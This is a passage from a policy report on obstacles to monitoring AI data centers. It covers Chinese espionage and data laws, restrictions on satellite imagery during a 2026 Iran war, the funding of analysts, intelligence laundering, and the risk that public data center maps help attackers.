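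The Data Security Law is even broader. China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as any record of information, and people who process data outside China can be liable if they harm China's national security. Officials draw up catalogs of "important data", and companies face restrictions on sending it abroad. Data brokers must ask where their data comes from and verify who is buying it. Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without Beijing's approval. A Chinese cloud company that wanted to clear itself in an American chip-smuggling case might therefore need that approval to hand over its server records.

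The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021) took effect in November 2021. It can apply to people abroad who analyse the behaviour of individuals in China. They may make reasonable use of information about a person that is already public, but need consent if the use would greatly affect that person. The law has an exception for news reporting in the public interest but no general exception for academic research. A study of what share of DeepSeek's staff trained abroad is probably safe, while a file linking a named engineer to a foreign military is much riskier.

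China's 2017 Surveying and Mapping Law requires foreigners to get approval before surveying or mapping anywhere in the country's land, waters or airspace (English text held by the FAO). China Daily's *Penalties rise for illegal mapping* (2017) reports that the military must also agree. A foreigner who flew a drone over Huawei's Horinger site to measure its cooling towers could easily break this law. Buying a satellite image from abroad is much safer because satellites orbit above Chinese airspace.

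The newest rules, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on April 7, 2026, concern supply chains. Article 13 covers people who collect information about supply chains inside China. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, calls the article an explicit ban on unauthorised investigations. The American law firm Steptoe thinks it creates no new ban, because it applies only to someone who is already breaking another Chinese law. The text supports Steptoe's reading, but a supplier who receives a questionnaire about its chips may still not want to risk answering.

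A companion regulation lets officials blacklist foreigners who promote foreign measures that China considers improper. It could conceivably apply to a think tank that campaigns for export controls, but China had not yet formally identified any such measure when Steptoe wrote its analysis. In June the commerce ministry added a 22-article procedure for supply-chain investigations, according to Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026). The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law matter less here because their main additions, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), are language on state support for AI.

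| Law | Acts it could reach | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law | Buying or passing on protected material for foreigners; knowingly helping | Below the criminal threshold: 15 days' detention; fines of 50,000 yuan for a person and 500,000 for an organisation, or five times the gains if these are large; deportation with a ten-year ban |
| Data Security Law | Sending important data abroad; selling data without checking sources and buyers; unapproved disclosure to foreign law enforcement | 10 million yuan for important data; ten times the gains for brokers; 5 million yuan for unapproved disclosure |
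| Personal Information Protection Law | Compiling files on people in China | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue; a blacklist for foreign organisations |
| Surveying and Mapping Law | Measuring or mapping a site without approval | 1 million yuan; confiscation of equipment and results; expulsion |
| 2026 supply-chain regulations | Supplier interviews, questionnaires or audits that break another Chinese law | Whatever that other law provides |

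Ten million yuan is about $1.4 million. According to Shine's *Mapping law fine meant to 'intimidate'*, an official said legislators had chosen the upper limit for mapping fines to "intimidate".

### How outsiders lost access

The best-known enforcement case began before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and detained five Chinese employees. That July, the city's statistics bureau imposed a penalty of about $1.5 million on the firm for conducting surveys for foreigners without approval. Investigators who study only the espionage law could therefore miss the rule that officials use against them.

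In May 2023, Chinese state television showed raids on Capvision, which arranges paid conversations between clients and industry experts. It reported that a court had sentenced one of those experts, who worked for a state-owned company, to six years in prison for passing on secrets. Analysts could once have used a service like this to ask how full a data center was, but the Capvision case made it dangerous for experts to answer.

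Chinese databases became less accessible to foreigners at about the same time. CNKI, China's main academic database, told foreign universities that from April 2023 they would lose access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The financial data company Wind stopped giving many foreign customers company-registry records, and two popular company-search services became unavailable to many users outside mainland China. Military procurement sites also became harder to reach.

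According to the Wall Street Journal, American think tanks had helped to bring this about. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed 343 AI contracts it found among some 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records. The study showed what the military was buying, and it also showed Chinese officials how much these records revealed.

No published rule required every one of these closures, but vendors have good reason to be cautious. Suppose a company earns 200,000 yuan a year from a foreign subscriber and fears a fine of 10 million yuan. A 2% annual risk of that fine would offset all the revenue from that customer. In March 2024, China's internet regulator eased the rules by letting companies assume that their data was not "important" unless officials had told them it was or published a notice to that effect. This reduced the risk for ordinary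 trade, but not necessarily for companies selling military tenders.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency, now warns the public directly about foreign spying. It had long avoided publicity and set up its first public hotline and website only in 2015, according to KEYT's *China sees foreign threats 'everywhere' as powerful spy agency takes center stage*. Global Times' *China's MSS warns public of overseas espionage threats through professional networking apps* (2024) covers a warning about sites where people post their real names and work histories. Analysts use the same sites to trace AI researchers. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies conduct intelligence collection under guise of surveys* (2025) reports that the ministry is also suspicious of academic exchanges and hobby groups. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*,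 argues that the campaign tries to instil suspicion of foreigners as well as to educate.

China also punishes foreign research firms. In December 2023 it sanctioned Kharon, an American data company, along with its director of investigations and Nicole Morgret, an analyst affiliated with C4ADS. Fortune (2023) reported that China barred them from the country, froze any assets they had there and forbade people in China to deal with them. The foreign ministry called this retaliation for an American government report on human rights in Xinjiang.

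In October 2025, China added TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see who made them, to its unreliable entity list. People in China may no longer send the company data or sensitive information, according to China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* notes that TechInsights had helped reveal TSMC's role in Huawei's Ascend 910B, which exposed TSMC to a possible American fine of $1 billion. Tom's Hardware expects TechInsights to still be able to take apart any Chinese chip it obtains abroad.

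### What still works from abroad

| Source | Access from abroad | Use in AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Open to buyers | The Horinger estimate |
| Civilian tenders and local government notices | Partly open | C4ADS's chip purchases; Bloomberg's Xinjiang investigation; the opening date of a Horinger building |
| Military tenders | Largely closed | CSET's 2021 study would be hard to repeat |
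| Company registers | Restricted, with gaps | C4ADS's work on Megaspeed's owners |
| Theses and yearbooks on CNKI | Suspended for foreign universities in 2023 | Tracing researchers and local electricity use |
| Papers in international journals and online | Open | Studies of DeepSeek's authors |
| Chips on the open market | Open to anyone who can buy one | TechInsights' work on Huawei |
| Interviews and site visits | Dangerous for people in China | Checking whether chips have arrived |

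The sources that remain open are still useful despite the closures. C4ADS found restricted chips listed in Chinese government records from January 2026, almost three years after the crackdown began. But the buyers in those records were universities and research institutes, so an analyst who relied only on civilian tenders would conclude that they, rather than the military, were the main customers.

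Nobody kept a count of Chinese sites before 2023, so the decline in AI monitoring can't be measured well. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September 2026 were Chinese. If all three were the size of Horinger, they would have about 243,000 H100e between them, or roughly 14% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. Epoch AI's worldwide coverage at the time was 44%. Even if the three sites were twice as large, coverage of China would be only 27%.

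The laws account for only part of this difference. Epoch AI also adds the largest sites first, and those are American. More researchers who read Chinese could probably add several sites under current Chinese law. The laws matter more for details that cannot be seen in images, such as the type of chip and the customer.

### Who bears the risk

Foreign researchers who never visit China risk little more than losing the chance to go. Foreigners inside the country risk prison. In July 2025, a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years for espionage. Chinese citizens face most of the danger, and they cannot escape it by going home. The five Mintz employees were held for up to two years before the company announced their release in March 2025.

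People who take small jobs online may not realise the legal risk. Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases involving online romance* (2026) describes an unemployed man who accepted 500 yuan ($70) per assignment to photograph places near the border. His customer claimed to be a photographer but, according to the MSS, worked for foreign intelligence. The man had photographed military sites, which is much more serious than photographing a commercial data center. But the police would see little difference if a foreign research group hired someone to check whether the fans at Horinger were running.

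The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by China Daily, allows up to ten days' detention for someone who knows of another person's espionage crime and refuses to give evidence about it. Internet and delivery companies must also help investigators. A Chinese source can therefore expect little protection from friends or from an encrypted parcel of documents. Borrowing a Chinese colleague's database account also offers little protection, because investigators can trace the account to the colleague.

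Steptoe expects Chinese suppliers to cooperate less with foreign customers who ask about their supply chains, even for legitimate reasons, because the 2026 regulations make such questions look more suspicious.

### Beijing's stated reasons

Chinese officials argue that outsiders can assemble secrets from individually harmless information. In Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026), the Ministry of State Security warns of "jigsaw-style" collection, in which someone photographs related equipment at several exhibitions and works out how the whole weapon system operates. This fairly describes open-source intelligence, a method that works for graduate students as well as spies.

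Officials also say that foreign research leads to sanctions. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused TechInsights of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies and of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan. The first charge has some basis, since American officials use such research and C4ADS presents its own findings as a reason to enforce export controls more strongly. A justice ministry official gave a broader reason for the 2026 regulations. According to Zhong Lun's translation, the official said that other countries had passed laws to protect their supply chains and China had no dedicated law.

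In September 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, called Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. *China slams US espionage against Chinese enterprises* (闫, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry denounced this as "bandit logic" and threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law. Ellis's statement gives Chinese officials reason to suspect that an American asking about a data center may be a spy.

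But secrecy also protects activity that would embarrass the government. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) cites a report that an MSS working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. If the report is right, the agency warning citizens about foreign researchers is also involved in the trade that some of those researchers are trying to trace.

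### Secrecy in the United States

American companies hide data centers too, mainly through contracts. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before naming the company behind a project. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers had signed them. Residents may learn which company is involved only after the council has voted.

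Public records are also patchy, because some local governments keep permits offline and some resist disclosure. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used. It gave up after 13 months, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

The newspaper won because it could use a public-records law, and its reporters did not risk prison for asking. An American nondisclosure agreement binds the people who sign it, but a journalist who obtains the document from someone else can usually publish it. Chinese law can apply to everyone involved, and an investigator there cannot easily know in advance what it forbids.

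This difference distorts comparisons between the two countries. Suppose each has 50 large data centers, and public researchers find 80% of those in one and 20% of those in the other. Their map will show 40 sites in the first country and 10 in the second. They could correct for this if they knew the detection rates. But if they know only that they find between 10% and 40% of the second country's sites, its total could be anywhere from 25 to 100.

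People who count only the sites on the map will underestimate China, while those who rely on announcements may overestimate it, because local officials and companies there publish ambitious plans that depend on chips they never obtain. People who distrust China can assume the worst about whatever remains unknown. Chinese analysts can read American permits and Epoch AI's database for free, so Beijing probably has less need for spies to find American data centers than Washington has to find Chinese ones.

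Openness also affects which country appears to break more rules. Campaigners in Memphis could photograph xAI's turbines, look up its permits and threaten to sue. Someone who did the same at a Chinese site would take a personal risk, and might not find a permit to compare with the photograph.

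## Who controls the images and pays the analysts

Chinese law cannot stop a foreigner from buying a satellite photograph of Huawei's Horinger site. But the company that sells it usually needs a government licence and earns much of its money from governments. Many analysts who study such photographs also depend on government grants or a few wealthy donors.

### From the satellite to the analyst

Satellite companies take images under licences from their home governments and often sell them through resellers. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licences. Captions in FAS's study show that the European company Airbus took Epoch AI's picture of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and that the reseller Apollo Mapping supplied it. Apollo Mapping also sells images from Maxar, an American company now called Vantor, according to its web page *Update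 On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*.

| Supplier | Home | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (free) | European Union | 10 metres |
| Planet's daily images | United States | 3–5 metres |
| Planet's SkySat | United States | Under 1 metre |
| BlackSky's newest satellites | United States | 35 centimetres |
| Vantor and Airbus, sharpest images | United States; Europe | About 30 centimetres |

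BlackSky's older satellites had a resolution of only one metre, according to the space news outlet Payload, so the choice of suppliers has improved. But few companies sell images with the resolution of about 30 centimetres that analysts need to estimate cooling capacity.

FAS gives image prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, an image of a 5 km by 5 km area costs $375. One such image a month for each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $446,000 a year, or almost $3 million at $100 per square kilometre. A newspaper can afford a few images for one story, but continuous monitoring needs steady funding.

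Governments buy far more. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026) reports that they account for most of Planet's revenue, which reached a record $81.3 million in one quarter. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of the business, up more than 50% in a year. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, signed ten-year contracts worth up to $3.24 billion with Maxar and up to $1.02 billion with BlackSky. If the agency used every option, BlackSky would receive about $102 million a year, roughly its total revenue in 2024. Vantor is privately owned and does not have to publish a breakdown of its customers.

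### The images of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first days of the war, journalists used commercial satellite images to study a missile strike that killed about 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in Minab. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) explains that the images showed a precision weapon had hit the school, while videos helped identify the missile as an American Tomahawk. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

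On March 6, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. On March 11 it told customers that the delay would increase to 14 days and cover all of Iran. The company said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied forces and civilians.

On April 4, Planet stopped supplying images of the region indefinitely, including those it had taken since March 9. It told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this voluntarily. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) quotes the company as saying the policy would last "until the conflict ends". Planet would release individual images only for urgent needs or in the public interest.

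Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The company was already applying its own limits on who can buy images of places where American and allied forces are operating. CJR notes that Vantor had been giving the press selected pictures, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. A company can influence what the public knows by choosing which accurate pictures to release.

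The backdating weakens the security argument for the April decision. Under the 14-day rule, images taken up to March 21 were already due for release by April 4, when the oldest images Planet withheld were 26 days old. Images that old would have been of little use for targeting mobile troops or ships, though they might still have shown Iran which fixed targets it had damaged. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem. He suspected that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed.

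CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies. Iran acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and in May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images.

### What journalists could still see

Journalists could no longer quickly check each side's claims about a strike. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours, when accounts still conflict. Even a two-week delay made Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, qualify its early findings more carefully.

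The Washington Post counted the damage to American bases by starting with pictures from Iran. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Post's reporters located 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. The reporters found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. Iran had an obvious motive to publish its successes, but older Planet images showed ten damaged structures that were not in the Iranian pictures.

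Sentinel-2's pixels are too large to show damage to many individual buildings. Bellingcat used radar data from its sister satellite Sentinel-1 to map damage across the region, and other journalists bought sharp images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Airbus would not tell CJR whether it had its own restrictions.

Access to the free European images was not fully guaranteed either. The Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman, after an American request on May 26. The coordinates enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometres of open sea, so the delay could hide ships but not bases or buildings. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported the decision in July, soon after the United States resumed its attacks on Iran. The EU declared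 the decision void two weeks after publishing it.

But Bellingcat found in October that Sentinel images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been arriving more than 24 hours late since March. AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Commission then admitted to "restrictive measures", without confirming where they applied, and said such procedures are normally secret. The delays did not cover the whole region. Al-Monitor's *Likely oil slicks in Strait of Hormuz after US tanker strikes* (2026) describes experts studying a European satellite image on the day it was taken.

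Planet has since restored some access. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on July 5 that images of the Middle East were returning, and Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) includes a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on September 18. But in late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) still described the restoration as partial. Columbro (2026) wrote in *Se si spengono i satelliti* that newspapers had fewer and poorer images than before the war. The restrictions also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes that images help people assess harm to civilians there.

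### A request instead of an order

The US government can order companies to stop taking or selling images. This power is called shutter control, and since 1992 it has been a condition of every American commercial imaging licence. CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. Since 2020, the rules have required any restriction to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

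A voluntary request has no such limits. Planet could legally have refused, but the request came from its largest customer. Other customers had no government order to challenge in court, and the Pentagon would not confirm that it had made the request. A formal order might therefore have given the public more information and a clearer end date.

The government had avoided a formal order before by buying the images instead. When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could take images with a resolution of one metre. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the satellite's images of the country, starting with a payment of about $1.9 million. Kruczek points out that there are now too many satellites for the government to buy all their images.

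Restrictions on American companies also lose their effect when foreign competitors sell comparable images. A 1997 law bars American companies from selling sharper images of Israel than foreign suppliers offer. NOAA kept the limit at two metres until 2020, then lowered it to 40 centimetres after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries were already selling sharper images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped covering in 2026.

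The United States has also cut off an ally's access to satellite images. In March 2025, Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and officials suspended its access to an online service that provided commercial images bought by the US government. They restored access within days. Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere, but it had little time to replace a service it was using in a war. CJR reports that foreign governments became more interested in having their own satellites afterwards.

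Owning satellites reduces this dependence without ending it. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites that it can point where it likes, but it built them with a company in Finland, which is subject to EU export rules. Germany is renting instead, and Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026) announces that German civil authorities will have satellite capacity reserved for them alone. Neither arrangement guarantees journalists access. Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for humanitarian workers and reporters, but it still has to raise the money and find a country outside American control to license the satellite.

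### What a blackout would do to AI monitoring

Planet's restrictions covered the Emirates, where FAS had studied Khazna's data center in Ajman. OpenAI and its partners are building a much larger data center in Abu Dhabi, and Iran has threatened to attack it. A 14-day delay would hardly affect research on buildings that take well over a year to finish, but an indefinite blackout could hide most of the construction from anyone who relied on American companies. Sentinel-2 images would still show when the builders cleared the ground and put up the walls, but analysts would need images from Airbus or another foreign supplier to count the cooling fans.

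A government could also ask companies to withhold images of its own data centers. The 1972 missile agreements barred each superpower from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites, but they did not protect the public's right to buy satellite images. An AI agreement that relied on public monitoring would need a similar promise not to interfere with commercial images, and probably suppliers in several countries.

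### Who pays for the analysis

Grants affect what researchers can study, even when funders never ask them to change a conclusion. The State Department created the Conflict Observatory in 2022 to document war crimes in Ukraine. The program paid for work by Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which used satellite images and public records to trace children whom Russia had taken. The government, the lab's main sponsor, ended the funding in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the quality of the lab's work. The lab kept going with private donations.

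Other groups that had seemed separate lost money when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, because they depended on the same government. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, laid off roughly a fifth of its staff. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose annual reports list the State Department among its funders, paused research on China that American grants had supported.

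A group that refuses direct government funding can still face doubts about its independence. Bellingcat says it does not accept money directly from national governments, but it has disclosed past grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation that gets nearly all its money from the US Congress. The endowment was set up to be independent of the government, and Bellingcat has investigated American strikes as well as Russian ones. Still, a Russian official can cite the grants to dismiss Bellingcat's findings, and readers have to judge the evidence for themselves.

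Research on AI depends more on philanthropy. Epoch AI's largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The foundation has also given grants to CNAS, the GovAI research centre in Britain and Georgetown's CSET, which it helped to start in 2019 with $55 million. FAS discloses that a GovAI fellowship paid for its data center study. CNAS also lists the US Defense Department and arms manufacturers among its donors.

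When Epoch AI, CNAS and FAS agree about data centers or chips, readers may be seeing agreement among three groups partly funded by the same foundation. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He and his foundation have long supported work on the dangers of advanced AI, so the groups are probably more likely to study those dangers than, for example, data centers' effects on local water supplies. This funding does not make their measurements wrong, and Epoch AI publishes enough of its method for critics to find mistakes.

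Money from AI companies creates a more direct conflict of interest. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder to be open about it. The episode is a good reason to check when a disclosure appeared as well as what it says.

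SemiAnalysis and other commercial firms earn their money from clients, which can make them less dependent on donors. But those clients pay for information that the public doesn't have. FAS notes that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based data center model instead of publishing it, so outsiders have fewer ways to check the results.

### Natanz and intelligence laundering

An analyst may also receive information instead of money. Intelligence laundering means passing state intelligence through a private group so that it looks like independent research. A government might do this to protect a spy, or because other countries would distrust the claim if it came from an intelligence agency. An official who gives information to a reporter is not laundering it if the article says it came from an official.

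The most debated case is the disclosure of Natanz. In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran described secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak at a press conference in Washington. It said the information came from its network inside Iran. The council was the political wing of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition movement that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation.

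The council described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December, David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images and concluded that the plant was probably for enriching uranium, a process that can produce material for a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003 and found centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

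The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis argued in 2006 that the council had not discovered Natanz, because American intelligence already knew about the site and had told the IAEA. This shows that the council was not the first to know, but it doesn't show that a government gave the council the information.

Connie Bruck reported more direct testimony in the New Yorker the same year. Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah, told her that the information had come from a "friendly government", which had offered it to more than one opposition group and did not want to be the public source. Many people have taken this to mean Israel. But Ahy belonged to a rival opposition faction and had a motive to belittle the council's achievement.

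The council was right about two secret sites in one announcement, so it was probably not guessing. It could have had a well-placed informant, help from a state, or both. Its later record makes help from a state seem more likely. In 2015 it announced another secret nuclear site near Tehran and illustrated the claim with a photograph of a vault door that came from an Iranian safe company's website. A group with excellent sources of its own should not have needed that picture. Its mistake about the purpose of Natanz fits either explanation, because an informant might not have known what the plant was for, and a state might have deliberately left that detail out. It is plausible that a state laundered its intelligence through the council, but nobody has proved it.

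If a state did supply the information, Natanz is a poor example of outsiders replacing spies, because spies would have found the site and private groups would only have announced and explained it. Albright and Hinderstein's analysis would still be open-source work, since anyone could buy the images and check their reasoning.

A hidden common source also makes evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a public report and a secret assessment each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If both rely on the same informant, that chance could be as high as 20%, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

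Laundered information can also be false. On September 8, 2002, the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television that day to support the government's case. The tubes were for rockets, but people who heard only Cheney could have thought that journalists had independently confirmed the officials' claim.

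### How a reader could spot a planted finding

The most useful question is how the investigators knew where to look. Epoch AI explained each step that led it to Amazon's Mississippi site, but the Iranian council never published a comparable account. A researcher who announces the coordinates of a hidden data center in the Chinese desert should be able to say whether the lead came from a tender, a power line or a person.

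Readers can also check whether a report's conclusions go beyond its evidence. An image can support a count of cooling towers, but if the report also names the chips inside the building, that information must have come from another source. Timing may be suspicious too, for example when a claim appears just before a vote on sanctions. Funding disclosures help readers judge a report, as does a record of publishing findings that the funder would dislike.

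A careful intelligence service could get around all of these checks by giving an analyst only a location and letting the analyst do honest work from there. Another researcher could repeat every measurement and still not discover the tip. The analyst might not know that the tip came from an intelligence service if it arrived through a businessman or an anonymous email. The timing of a publication is weak evidence of a tip, since independent researchers also publish when politicians are paying attention.

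The same signs can make honest work look suspicious. C4ADS or Bloomberg may have to hide how they found a Chinese document to keep its source out of prison, and good professional disclosure rules have to allow for that. A reader can therefore often confirm that a building exists and has cooling towers, but may never learn who first pointed it out or which other buildings that person chose not to mention.

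## Data center maps as information for attackers

Anyone can open a data center map, including someone who wants to destroy the data centers on it. This danger was largely hypothetical until March 1, 2026, the second day of the Iran war, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf. According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), no state had previously deliberately attacked commercial data centers during a war.

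### The strikes on Amazon and the threat to Stargate

Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site in the United Arab Emirates. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that the company confirmed the next day that drones had directly struck two of its facilities there and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. Euronews (2026) instead attributes the Bahrain damage to falling debris from another attack.

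The strikes disrupted banks, payment companies and ride-hailing services across the Gulf. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon said in September it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones, more than Amazon had described in March.

Iran's own claims are harder to check. Its Revolutionary Guard took responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it "highly likely" that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, since its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target. Iran also claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. Dubai's media office denied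 it the same day.

On April 3, a Revolutionary Guard general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of the Stargate site that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. The video opens with a blurred satellite view of the desert, then switches to sharp night-vision footage of the campus, with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Zolfaghari said Iran would attack if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Three days later, The Next Web reported that Iran had not carried out the threat.

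No public evidence shows that Iran used a private researcher's map for the strikes or the video. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, so the sites that Iran hit were probably too old for Epoch AI's database. Stargate is the kind of site Epoch AI tracks, but its backers had already announced it, and it covers about 19 square kilometres of desert. The video was a boast that Iran could see more than a public mapping service shows. That may be true, but the footage does not prove where Iran got its information.

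### What a map adds to what attackers know

The American research institute RAND studied a similar problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when officials worried that terrorists would use government maps. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) proposed asking whether the information would be useful to attackers, whether they could get it elsewhere, and whether the security gained by withholding it would outweigh the harm to legitimate users. Nextgov's *Rand* (2004) reports that fewer than 1% of the 629 federal datasets RAND examined (six at most) appeared to have notable value to an attacker.

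That result is less reassuring now than it was in 2004. RAND reached it partly because public maps often lacked the detail and up-to-date information attackers need. But Epoch AI now publishes dated, labelled, high-resolution images. RAND also did not rule out attackers exploiting future public data.

RAND's question of whether the same information is available elsewhere should still come first. Google publishes a directory of its data centers, and FAS points to commercial listings and an atlas from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. So the addresses of most large sites were public before any AI researcher mapped them.

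| Information | What a state already has | What others can find without the map | What the map adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Its own or purchased satellite images | Directories, local news | Saves searching; matters most for unannounced sites |
| Function | Possibly intercepted messages or agents | Company announcements | Separates AI sites from ordinary data centers |
| Ownership and users | Possibly the same secret sources | Permits, company registers | Connects shell companies to famous names |
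| Layout | Sharp images and trained analysts | Images for sale | Labels that a non-expert can understand |
| Timing | Repeated images | Local news, free coarse images | Dates when buildings started running |

A state gains little from most of these maps. Iran has its own satellite and can also look at what others publish. Asia Times describes MizarVision, a Chinese company that buys images from non-American suppliers, processes them with AI and posts the results on social media, beyond the reach of American restrictions. A map might still help a state decide which sites to attack first. In March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of technology targets, and Euronews reports that most were included for their role in developing AI or coordinating cloud services. The listed companies advertise that work, though, so a state can learn about it without a map.

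An armed group without satellites has more to gain from a public map of data centers than a state that has them, unless a friendly state already supplies the group with intelligence. The group may have weapons that can do serious damage but nobody who can tell an AI data center from a warehouse.

A lone saboteur can usually find the nearest data center without a map. A map would be more useful to someone who wanted to target AI in particular, because most data centers do little AI work. But one person can rarely do much damage to such a large building.

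The risk a map adds, for an attacker who is already determined to try, is roughly:

Added risk = increase in the chance of having the necessary information × chance of success with it

In an invented example, if a map raises a state's chance of having the information it needs from 98% to 99%, and its attack would then succeed half the time, the map adds half a percentage point to the risk of a successful attack. For an armed group, a rise from 60% to 90% with a 10% chance of success adds three points. For a lone saboteur, a rise from 50% to 95% with a 1% chance of success adds just under half a point. The map adds the most risk in the armed group's case because the group is both fairly capable and poorly informed.

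Nobody knows the real figures, and the number of people in each category who would try matters just as much. The calculation is also very different for a secret site. If researchers reveal a data center that no other outsider knew about, even a hostile state may learn something it could not have found quickly on its own.

### Plots and threats in the United States

In early 2021, Seth Pendley, a Texas man who wanted to attack Amazon's servers, sent an informant a list of data center addresses and later a map he had drawn of one in Virginia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers* describes how he tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI employee, who gave him fakes. He was sentenced to ten years in prison. The plot predates Epoch AI's database by more than four years, and the announcement of his plea gives no source for the addresses.

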